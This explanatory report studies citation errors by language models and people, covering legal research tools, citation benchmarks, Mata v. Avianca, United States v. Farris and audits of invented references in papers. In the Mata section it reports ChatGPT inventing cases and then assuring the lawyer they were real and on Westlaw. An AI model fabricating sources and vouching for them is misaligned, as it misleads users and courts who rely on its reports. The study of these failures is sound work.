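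In 2024, Kallini and colleagues tested Chomsky and colleagues' prediction about impossible languages by training small GPT-2 models on English and on distorted versions of it, for example with the words shuffled or with a marker placed a fixed number of words after each verb. The models learned ordinary English more readily than the distorted versions. This counts against the prediction, though the study covered only a small set of artificial languages. None of this shows that children learn grammar as models do.

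The dispute has little bearing on citations either way.

A fabricated reference usually has correct grammar and formatting, and a theory of how people learn syntax doesn't explain how they find out whether Shannon wrote a particular article.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) describes language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people have already said. Children imitate too, but they also act on the world, see what happens and revise their beliefs. In one test, people and models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but a round-bottomed teapot is more useful for drawing a circle. Children aged 3 to 7 mostly chose the useful object, while the models of the time did so less often. Gopnik returned to the theme in *What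 Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026).

Imitation describes pretraining fairly well, but it leaves out post-training. Frank calls training on human feedback a kind of "interaction training" and considers it the likely reason that ChatGPT responds appropriately in conversation. Training that uses a program to check answers goes further, because it rewards the model for being right. But children and models still differ in what they are rewarded for. In Goupil and colleagues' experiment, a parent helped an infant who asked, whereas many of the tests that developers use give a model no credit for admitting ignorance.

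Kalai and colleagues also compare language models with people. They argue that school exams often reward guessing too, and that people learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, from the consequences of being wrong. They offer this as a remark, not a finding. The infant studies suggest that this learning starts long before anyone sits an exam, but they fit the idea that people learn from consequences, because asking for help benefited the infants.

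### People invent and misquote too

Adults also state things they don't know. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people looked at photographs of two faces, chose the more attractive one and then explained their choice. On some trials, the researchers secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

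In 2015, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning documented a human error closer to a fabricated citation. They asked people how well they knew financial terms, a few of which the researchers had made up, such as "pre-rated stocks". People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim familiarity with the invented terms. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a comparable mistake when a familiar researcher's name suppressed its tendency to decline to answer.

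Scholars were making citation errors long before language models. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked 32,074 quotations from 1984 to 2022 against their sources. "Quotation" here means any claim attributed to a source. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. In one example, authors claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition.

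The rate has not improved over time, although the published estimate fell from 25.4% in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) to 16.9% in the newer review. Many of the underlying studies counted references instead of quotations, and a paper can quote the same reference several times. The newer review estimates the missing quotation counts, which lowers the error rates. The same method gives 17.0% for the 28 older studies. Studies that needed no such estimate had an average error rate of 21.5%, so the true figure may be higher than 16.9%.

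Most of these errors were misdescribed sources, but corrupted citations were also common. De Lacey and colleagues found bibliographic errors in about a quarter of the references they checked in medical journals from 1984. Walters and Wilder found substantive errors in a similar share of GPT-4's real references (24%), though the two studies defined errors differently.

Fabricated citations did exist, but they are harder to count because a checker has to obtain a source before judging whether a quotation is accurate. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* quotes Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, warning that cited sources are "occasionally even imaginary". In 2017, Anne-Wil Harzing described a nonexistent paper, "The art of writing a scientific article", that had collected nearly 400 citations. It was a sample reference from the publisher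 Elsevier's formatting instructions, and some authors had apparently left it in their lists by accident.

That error came from copying. People usually copy references from a document, a database or someone else's list, whereas a model without retrieval writes them from memory. A fairer comparison would be to have researchers write thirty references from memory, with volume and page numbers, then count how many details they left blank and how many they made up.

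## What search repairs, and which citation errors remain

With retrieval, a language model can copy a reference from a document instead of writing it from memory, which prevents many fabricated citations. But answering with retrieval takes several steps, and an error can occur at each one.

### From the query to the citation

The model first has to decide whether to search. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models a search tool and asked them for the publication details of 931 papers. For 12% of the most-cited papers, GPT-5 answered without searching. It got about 85% of the details right when it didn't search, compared with 92% for the most-cited papers overall. Relying on memory may therefore have made it less accurate, even on famous work.

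A model that searches needs a good query. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial legal research tools and examined the causes of their errors. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence law. The tool needed to identify the legal issue before it could search for the right documents.

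The search may also return an unsuitable document, because search systems usually look for similar text, which may not be relevant. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a plaintiff named Luther. A legal document can also fit the question but be out of date. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it.

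Even when search finds a suitable document, the model can describe it wrongly. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

The model can also find the right document and still write the details from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch believe this was common in their test, but they couldn't confirm it because the companies' interfaces don't show whether a detail came from a retrieved page.

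Finally, the system has to attach a source to each claim. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw's database marks as no longer good law. The reader would then see the rule without the citation that could show it was outdated. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that general research assistants fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited.

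Magesh and colleagues estimated how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. An answer could have more than one cause:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning or fact | 28% | 61% | 49% |
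| Tool accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search engine would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, because Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but misread them. The estimates are rough, because the researchers could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which passages the model received.

### Three legal research tools in 2024

The companies had advertised retrieval as a solution to hallucination. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero".

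To test such claims, Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly beforehand, so that they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 were about a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had a false premise. They tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024 and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May.

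The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the point. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |
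| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Among complete answers, the rates were about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

All three legal tools hallucinated less often overall than GPT-4, which had no documents to work from. But when Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool answered, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison may have favoured the legal tools, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

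Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's tool hallucinated more than Lexis+ AI partly because its answers were longer, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer. If errors were spread evenly over the text, Lexis+ AI's rate would rise from 17% to about 26% if its answers were as long as Westlaw's. Length would then explain roughly half the gap between the two tools.

### The vendors' objections

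The first version of the study, from May 2024, didn't include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had tested the wrong product, Ask Practical Law AI, which isn't meant for researching case law. The researchers replied that the company had refused their requests for access to the right one several times. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and they added the Westlaw tool's results. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

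Thomson Reuters also objected to the study's questions. Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, wrote in a company post that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on real research questions, and that the study included kinds of question customers rarely or never asked. Magesh and colleagues answer that they chose difficult questions because lawyers need research most for those, and because the advertising didn't exclude them. They don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use, and they note that only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask.

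Both figures could be right for different questions. But the tools also hallucinated often on general legal research, which is an ordinary use. Dahn's post doesn't give the test questions or define accuracy, so the 90% figure is much harder to assess than the study's results.

LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that its promise concerned links, meaning that every linked citation led to a real document the user could open. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that standard. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, preferred the word "errors" because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. The study's results are compatible with the vendors' narrower claim that retrieval mostly prevents invented cases. Even if that claim is true, a real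 case may not support the sentence it follows.

### Newer tests

The 17–33% rates describe products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the results to current products. Even so, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quoted the range in the present tense in June 2026.

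Newer error rates can be hard to compare because researchers count different things. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) counts errors both by answer and by claim. The rate by answer is usually higher, because a long answer counts as wrong if it contains a single false claim.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) counted individual claims. They used 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, taking most of the legal ones from Magesh and colleagues' set. Another model played the user and asked follow-up questions. Outside programming, a claim failed if its reference was wrong or the source didn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. The rate with search was still high partly because the researchers deliberately chose obscure topics.

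Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a report with citations. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Same topic | Claim supported |
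|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

GPT-5.4's links always worked and nearly always led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of its cited claims passed the last check. That check was strict. It treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and it failed a claim even if the evidence was merely uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes an earlier benchmark in which cited pages supported 78% of claims for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. These results may differ as much because of how the claims were checked as because of which model was tested.

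When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked, and the cited pages were still on topic, about as often as before. The researchers think the models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. Agents that search more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

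### Publication details from three models with search

Rao and Callison-Burch tested the simpler task of copying a reference. They gave each model the title and first author's name of a real paper and asked for its BibTeX entry, the structured record many scientists use to build reference lists. The papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and included famous, little-cited and very recent work. Because every prompt named a real paper, the test measured how accurately the models described papers, not how often they invented them.

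GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash together produced 2,793 entries. Only 50.9% were correct in every detail, although most individual details were right:

| Result | Share of details |
|---|---|
| Correct | 83.6% |
| Missing | 10.1% |
| Partly correct | 3.5% |
| Invented | 1.8% |
| Taken from another paper or the wrong version | 1.0% |

About three-fifths of the errors were omissions, such as a missing issue number. Omissions are a nuisance but don't mislead anyone, so the share of entries with false details must be well below half. However, the researchers compared only the first author's surname. When they required every author's surname to match, accuracy for authors fell from about 91% to 80%.

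The models got 93% of details right for the most-cited papers and 65% for recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as evidence that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. But recent papers are also harder to find. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 60% for those published in 2025 to 35% for those from 2026, although its training data ended before 2025. The researchers attribute that drop to search engines not yet having indexed the newest papers. Gemini's accuracy fell by only 10 points between the most-cited and recent papers, so a good search system can make up for much of what a model hasn't learned.

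Most faulty entries had only one or two errors. Of the 1,372, 14 had three or more details taken from another paper or the wrong version.

To correct the entries, the researchers looked up each paper in a service that collects records from publishers and bibliographic databases, then had the model revise its entry to match the record. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of correct details became wrong. Revising the entries afterward worked better than letting the models use the same service while they searched and wrote, which made 4.8% of correct details wrong.

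Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the gain comes from separating the search from the revision. But the separate lookup started from the benchmark's record of each paper's web address or DOI, whereas a model consulting the service had to identify the paper first. Some of the gain must therefore come from starting with the right identifier. The same service supplied much of the answer key, which could inflate the gain, though the gain was no smaller in the fields where the researchers could compare records with another database.

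A program can also copy a database record directly, so that the model doesn't rewrite it. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a 2026 study by Szeider in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 found computer science papers from vague descriptions. With ordinary web search, 28.2% of the model's entries were perfect. The figure was 82.7% when the model picked a paper from a database and a program exported the record.

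### Why the remaining errors are harder to catch

Search helps most with the parts of a citation that a model can copy. A page range is almost impossible to guess, but once it is in the retrieved text, the model only has to repeat it. The model usually has to compose the sentence that describes the source, however, by condensing a long document, combining several documents or applying one to a new question. It can still make mistakes in doing this, even with the retrieved text available.

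Search therefore removes fabricated citations more effectively than misdescribed sources, so misdescribed sources make up a larger share of the errors that remain. That doesn't mean search makes them more common. In Fan and colleagues' test, the overall error rate fell by half. Corrupted citations also remain, when the model miscopies a detail or fills a gap from memory.

Each remaining error can do more harm because readers are less likely to notice it. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary by Magesh and colleagues, argues that a real source which doesn't support the claim may be worse than an invented case. A reader who clicks the link finds a genuine decision on the right subject and may stop checking. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls such a source a "near-miss authority", one that is on topic but doesn't support the point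 that matters.

### *United States v. Farris*

A criminal appeal shows how such errors reach a court. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer, represented John Farris, who was challenging a sentence lengthened for a leading role in drug trafficking. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a staff member uploaded case documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to produce a first draft, and Howe then spent six hours adding to it. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

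Every authority that the judges questioned was real. But three quotations in the brief did not appear in the sources it cited for them, and the judges couldn't find similar wording elsewhere. The brief also misdescribed two decisions. It cited *United States v. Washington* as reversing a similar sentence increase, when the court had upheld it. It cited *United States v. Anthony* as overturning an increase for lack of evidence that the defendant had directed anyone. That defendant had conceded the point, and the court overturned the increase because of how the lower court had counted the participants.

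Howe admitted that the quotations came from the AI tool and that nobody had checked the draft properly. The judges wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve him", and they cited Magesh and colleagues' study as a warning about tools from trusted providers. But the study had tested a different Westlaw product, and Howe's office acquired CoCounsel more than a year later. The opinion doesn't establish whether CoCounsel had retrieved the text of the decisions when drafting the brief. The case shows that a legal publisher's product can produce these errors, but not how often it does so or at which step.

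### What automatic checkers can catch

LexisNexis plans to tell its users what kind of false citation a judge is discussing in an opinion. The UNC Law Library lists the four kinds, and each calls for a different check:

| Error | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Invented citation | Looking it up in a database |
| Invented case name with another case's citation | Comparing the name with the database record |
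| Invented quotation from a real case | Searching the text of the decision |
| Invented holding (what the court decided) from a real case | Reading the decision |

A program can easily do the first three. Searching the text would have exposed all three quotations in *Farris*, but not the misdescriptions of *Washington* and *Anthony*.

A lookup can wrongly confirm a fake citation or miss a real one. After Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to the *Mata* decision, both Westlaw and Lexis briefly displayed its full text, with links to other fake cases. Both have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation, so a working link proves little unless the case names also match. A failed lookup doesn't prove that a citation was invented. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study of real papers, 11% of lookups found nothing, as did 18% of those for AI papers.

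Checking whether a source supports a claim is slower and less reliable than checking whether the reference is right. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two postgraduate students needed around 10 hours to extract and check about 120 claims because they had to understand the papers first. The researchers' automatic checker searches the web, opens pages and PDFs, selects the most relevant passages and has a model judge the claim. It agreed with the students 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right, but 87.9% on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time, so some cases were difficult for people too.

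When most citations are sound, a checker with 88% accuracy can flag more sound citations than unsupported ones. Suppose 10 of the 100 citations in a document are unsupported, and the checker is wrong about 12% of the sound citations and 12% of the unsupported ones. It will catch about nine of the ten unsupported citations and wrongly flag about eleven sound ones. Someone then has to read about twenty sources, which is still much less work than reading all hundred.

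In law, reading the cited source may not be enough to verify a citation. When Magesh and colleagues asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. *Reynolds* is a real case that no court had overturned, and Lexis marked it with a positive symbol. But the case describes the standard from an older one, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A checker that compared the answer only with *Reynolds* could have approved the citation.

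## How invented sources get past authors, reviewers and lawyers

A quick search would expose most fabricated citations, but many still reach judges and journal readers because everyone who handles the document either skips the search or disregards the result. *Mata v. Avianca* is an unusually well-documented example because Judge Castel questioned the lawyers under oath about each step.

### How invented cases reached a federal judge

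Roberto Mata sued Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023, the airline asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers decided to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

According to Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised only in state courts. His firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, and its subscription to another service, Fastcase, gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from the press and family members, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

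Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline. ChatGPT answered that it had, but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT invented them. All these requests assumed that helpful decisions existed. Few may have existed, since Castel later ruled that a bankruptcy can't pause the deadline.

ChatGPT gave Schwartz only summaries and excerpts, and he quoted from those. He wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury and submitted it on 1 March. LoDuca had checked it for style and grammar but had read none of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

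On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven of them by name. They added that the few they had found didn't support Mata's argument. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but didn't withdraw or explain the filing. He later testified that he thought ChatGPT must be finding the cases somewhere, and that they might be unpublished or hard to get.

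The court looked for the cases too, and couldn't find several of them. On 11 and 12 April, Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got a week's extension by telling the court that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. On 25 April, LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with full or partial texts of eight decisions from an unnamed "online database". He said he couldn't find the ninth, *Zicherman*.

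The lawyers later admitted that ChatGPT had generated six of the eight opinions. A careful reader would have noticed that something was wrong with them. *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into a different man's complaint that an airline refused to let him board. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as precedent and seems to confuse the District of Columbia with the state of Washington.

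On 4 May, Castel ordered LoDuca to show why the court should not punish him. Three weeks later, Schwartz admitted for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT. He submitted undated screenshots that showed him asking it whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. In his affidavit of 25 May, he suggested that he had asked before at least one of the filings and that ChatGPT had misled him. In a declaration on 6 June, he said that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer. If the second account is true, ChatGPT's false assurance played no part in either filing. Schwartz also first wrote that ChatGPT had supplemented his research, but at the hearing on 8 June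 he agreed that it had been his research.

On 22 June, Castel dismissed Mata's suit, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and ordered them to write to Mata. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reported that they also had to write to each judge whom the fake opinions named as an author. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's reply or his April orders, so the fine was largely for defending the invented cases.

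### A search that gave the right answer

Schwartz could have caught the invented cases before the first filing. He testified that he knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision. Entering the citation for *Varghese* would have led him to a different case.

Schwartz did search for *Varghese*, and he found nothing. His testimony leaves it unclear whether he searched before the 1 March filing or only before the 25 April one. The result was correct, but he explained it away by supposing that the case might be unpublished. That was a poor explanation, because the citation gave a volume and page of the *Federal Reporter*, where the decision should have been in print. Legal Dive quotes Castel's conclusion that Schwartz knew *Varghese* and *Zicherman* very probably didn't exist and "consciously avoided confirming that fact".

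LoDuca could have run the same search before signing. After 15 March, both lawyers had Avianca's list of seven suspect cases, which they could have checked in minutes. In April, they could have called the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* or looked up the case's docket number.

Schwartz had confirmed on Fastcase that two of ChatGPT's other cases were real. That probably made it easier for him to believe that the missing ones were also real but hard to find.

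### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis at HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions on similar filings in April 2025. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases that May. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. The software vendor Vaquill put the total at 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 American cases. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gave a total of 2,334 on 23 November.

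Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material hallucinated by AI, along with some in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. An entry can involve false quotations or misdescribed cases as well as fabricated citations, and one filing can contain many errors. For *Mata*, Charlotin lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Some entries aren't about citations, such as one from Brazil, where a court fined a lawyer who had attached a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

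The database leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed and allegations that the court never took up. Its coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. The UNC Law Library calls it "somewhat chilling" that the public sees only the instances where someone got caught and the court reported it.

Counts vary by database. In early June 2026, the UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, but 889 decisions with a warning about invented citations on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 British cases by late October, including suspected ones.

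### Who gets caught

About 60% of the American cases involve people who represent themselves, according to the UNC Law Library. They often can't afford a lawyer, and many also lack access to the databases that lawyers use to check citations.

Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked at the lawyers. She took 114 American cases from the database, dated June 2023 to October 2025, and identified the 129 firms and government offices involved:

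| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 or more lawyers | 11 | 9% |
| Government office | 2 | 2% |

The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 decisions named the AI tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in 6 and Claude in 5.

These figures don't show that lawyers in small practices are more careless. Pfefferkorn didn't compare the figures with the make-up of the profession, which she describes as dominated by small and solo practices. If most lawyers who file court papers work in such practices, most of those caught will too, even if they are no more careless than others. ChatGPT's share also partly reflects how many people use it.

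Small practices have more reasons to skip checking citations. Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads, too little support, and illness or caring duties that compete with work. Many of the lawyers also hadn't understood that AI tools can produce false results. But large firms can miss false citations too. In April 2026, according to freeCodeCamp, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an urgent brief with more than 40 of them, which the opposing lawyers found.

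Five of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample were involved in more than one case, and one was involved in four within 30 days. Being caught may not have changed their habits, or they may have filed the other papers before the first ruling.

### Wider use, better detection or worse checking

Part of the growth in Charlotin's database comes from how he built it. He started almost two years after *Mata*, so he had a backlog to add. He also relies partly on referrals, and the four or five interviews he gave each week for the first six months must have brought in more of them. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more alert to invented cases. The rise from 129 to 1,455 entries in a year therefore doesn't measure how much faster people were filing them.

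Wider use of AI explains some of the rest. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That rise is modest, but summer associates are a small group, and most of them already used AI. Use may have grown much faster among people who represent themselves in court.

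There is little evidence that lawyers check less than they used to. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many filings people write with AI and how many of those they check. The number of filings with invented citations could grow even if lawyers check as carefully as before. LoDuca's habit of signing a colleague's work without reading the cases it cited did little harm while the colleague found them in a law library, but it put invented cases before a judge once the colleague used ChatGPT.

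The number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider the total large. For comparison, US federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

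The latest figures are likely to rise, however. Between 17 May and 23 November, the database gained 879 entries. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, courts issued only about 700 such decisions in that period, so around 175 of the new entries were older decisions that Charlotin added late. Decisions also come months after the filings they concern (nearly four months in *Mata*).

If detected errors are really declining while more people use AI, there are fewer of them per use. Better models or more careful users could explain that. But search removes invented cases more effectively than misdescribed ones, which judges are less likely to notice, so some of the decline could reflect a shift to errors that are harder to detect.

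### An audit of 111 million references

The largest count of invented references in science comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) hold preprints, which authors post before peer review. PubMed Central holds published articles, mostly in medicine and biology, and the researchers sampled 10% of its papers since 2020.

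The researchers first searched for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and to repair titles that their software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

Some real works don't turn up in any of these searches, so Zhao and colleagues used the share of unmatched references from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. If 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% are now, they would attribute 0.4% of references to hallucination, without identifying which ones.

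The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the excess had reached these levels:

| Archive | Papers examined | Excess rate | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

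Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in the four archives in 2025. Their data ended in August, so the figure assumes that the trend continued to December. It also depends heavily on PubMed Central, which supplies almost two-thirds of the August total and whose count was apparently scaled up from the 10% sample. SSRN has by far the highest rate, 1.91%, but the smallest base. Its 767 invented references that month imply a total of only about 40,000 references.

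Most of the affected papers contained few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accepted some of a model's suggestions without looking them up, since a few authors who let a model write everything can't account for the pattern.

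Papers with invented citations tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last-listed authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last-listed authors on comparable papers. People new to a field are less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar. Invented citations were also more common in papers with one author or a small team, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

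The invented references often named prominent researchers. When Zhao and colleagues could match the named authors on arXiv to real people, those people had 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. This is to be expected, because productive researchers' names appear more often in training data. But the names in invented references were also 22% less likely to match any real person's profile, so models sometimes invent the names as well.

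### What an excess can prove

An excess over a baseline includes the effect of every change since 2022 that makes references harder to match. For example, a paper from August 2025 may cite works that are only weeks old and may not be in the databases yet, while databases have had years to index the works cited in a 2020 paper. The Google Scholar search should find many of the recent works, but probably not all.

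The evidence that language models are the main cause is still good. Across arXiv's subfields, invented references were more common where abstracts had more signs of AI-assisted writing, with a correlation of 0.44, and the same relationship held for individual papers. Slow indexing wouldn't easily produce that pattern. Other explanations are possible, though. For example, authors in a hurry may both use AI more and take less care with references from any source.

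AI-assisted writing spread quickly in early 2023, more than a year before the steepest rise in invented references. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later rise reflects AI search and research assistants that supply citations automatically. The tests of retrieval showed that such tools invent a smaller share of their references than a model working from memory, but they could still increase the total if they led many more authors to let a model choose their references.

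The method can also undercount or overcount invented citations. It accepts a title when Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented work that people copy from one another can pass as real. It also misses citations that give a real title with the wrong authors or journal. It tolerates small spelling differences, but it may count a real work as invented if a model has heavily reworded the title. In the earlier check of GPT-5.1's unmatched references, about half were real works with garbled titles, so some of the excess may be corrupted citations.

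### Papers checked by hand

Smaller studies avoid part of this uncertainty by looking up suspicious references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from six leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged 4,104 unmatched references in 2,950 papers. They then checked those papers by hand, stopping in each at the first reference they judged false.

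They found false references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last of the six conferences, the share was 3.7%. More than 100 of the affected EMNLP papers were in the main programme or its companion volume, so the problem wasn't confined to workshops.

The true share is probably higher, because Sakai and colleagues searched only for references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences. But as well as invented references, they counted references to real papers that got at least two key details wrong, such as the title and authors.

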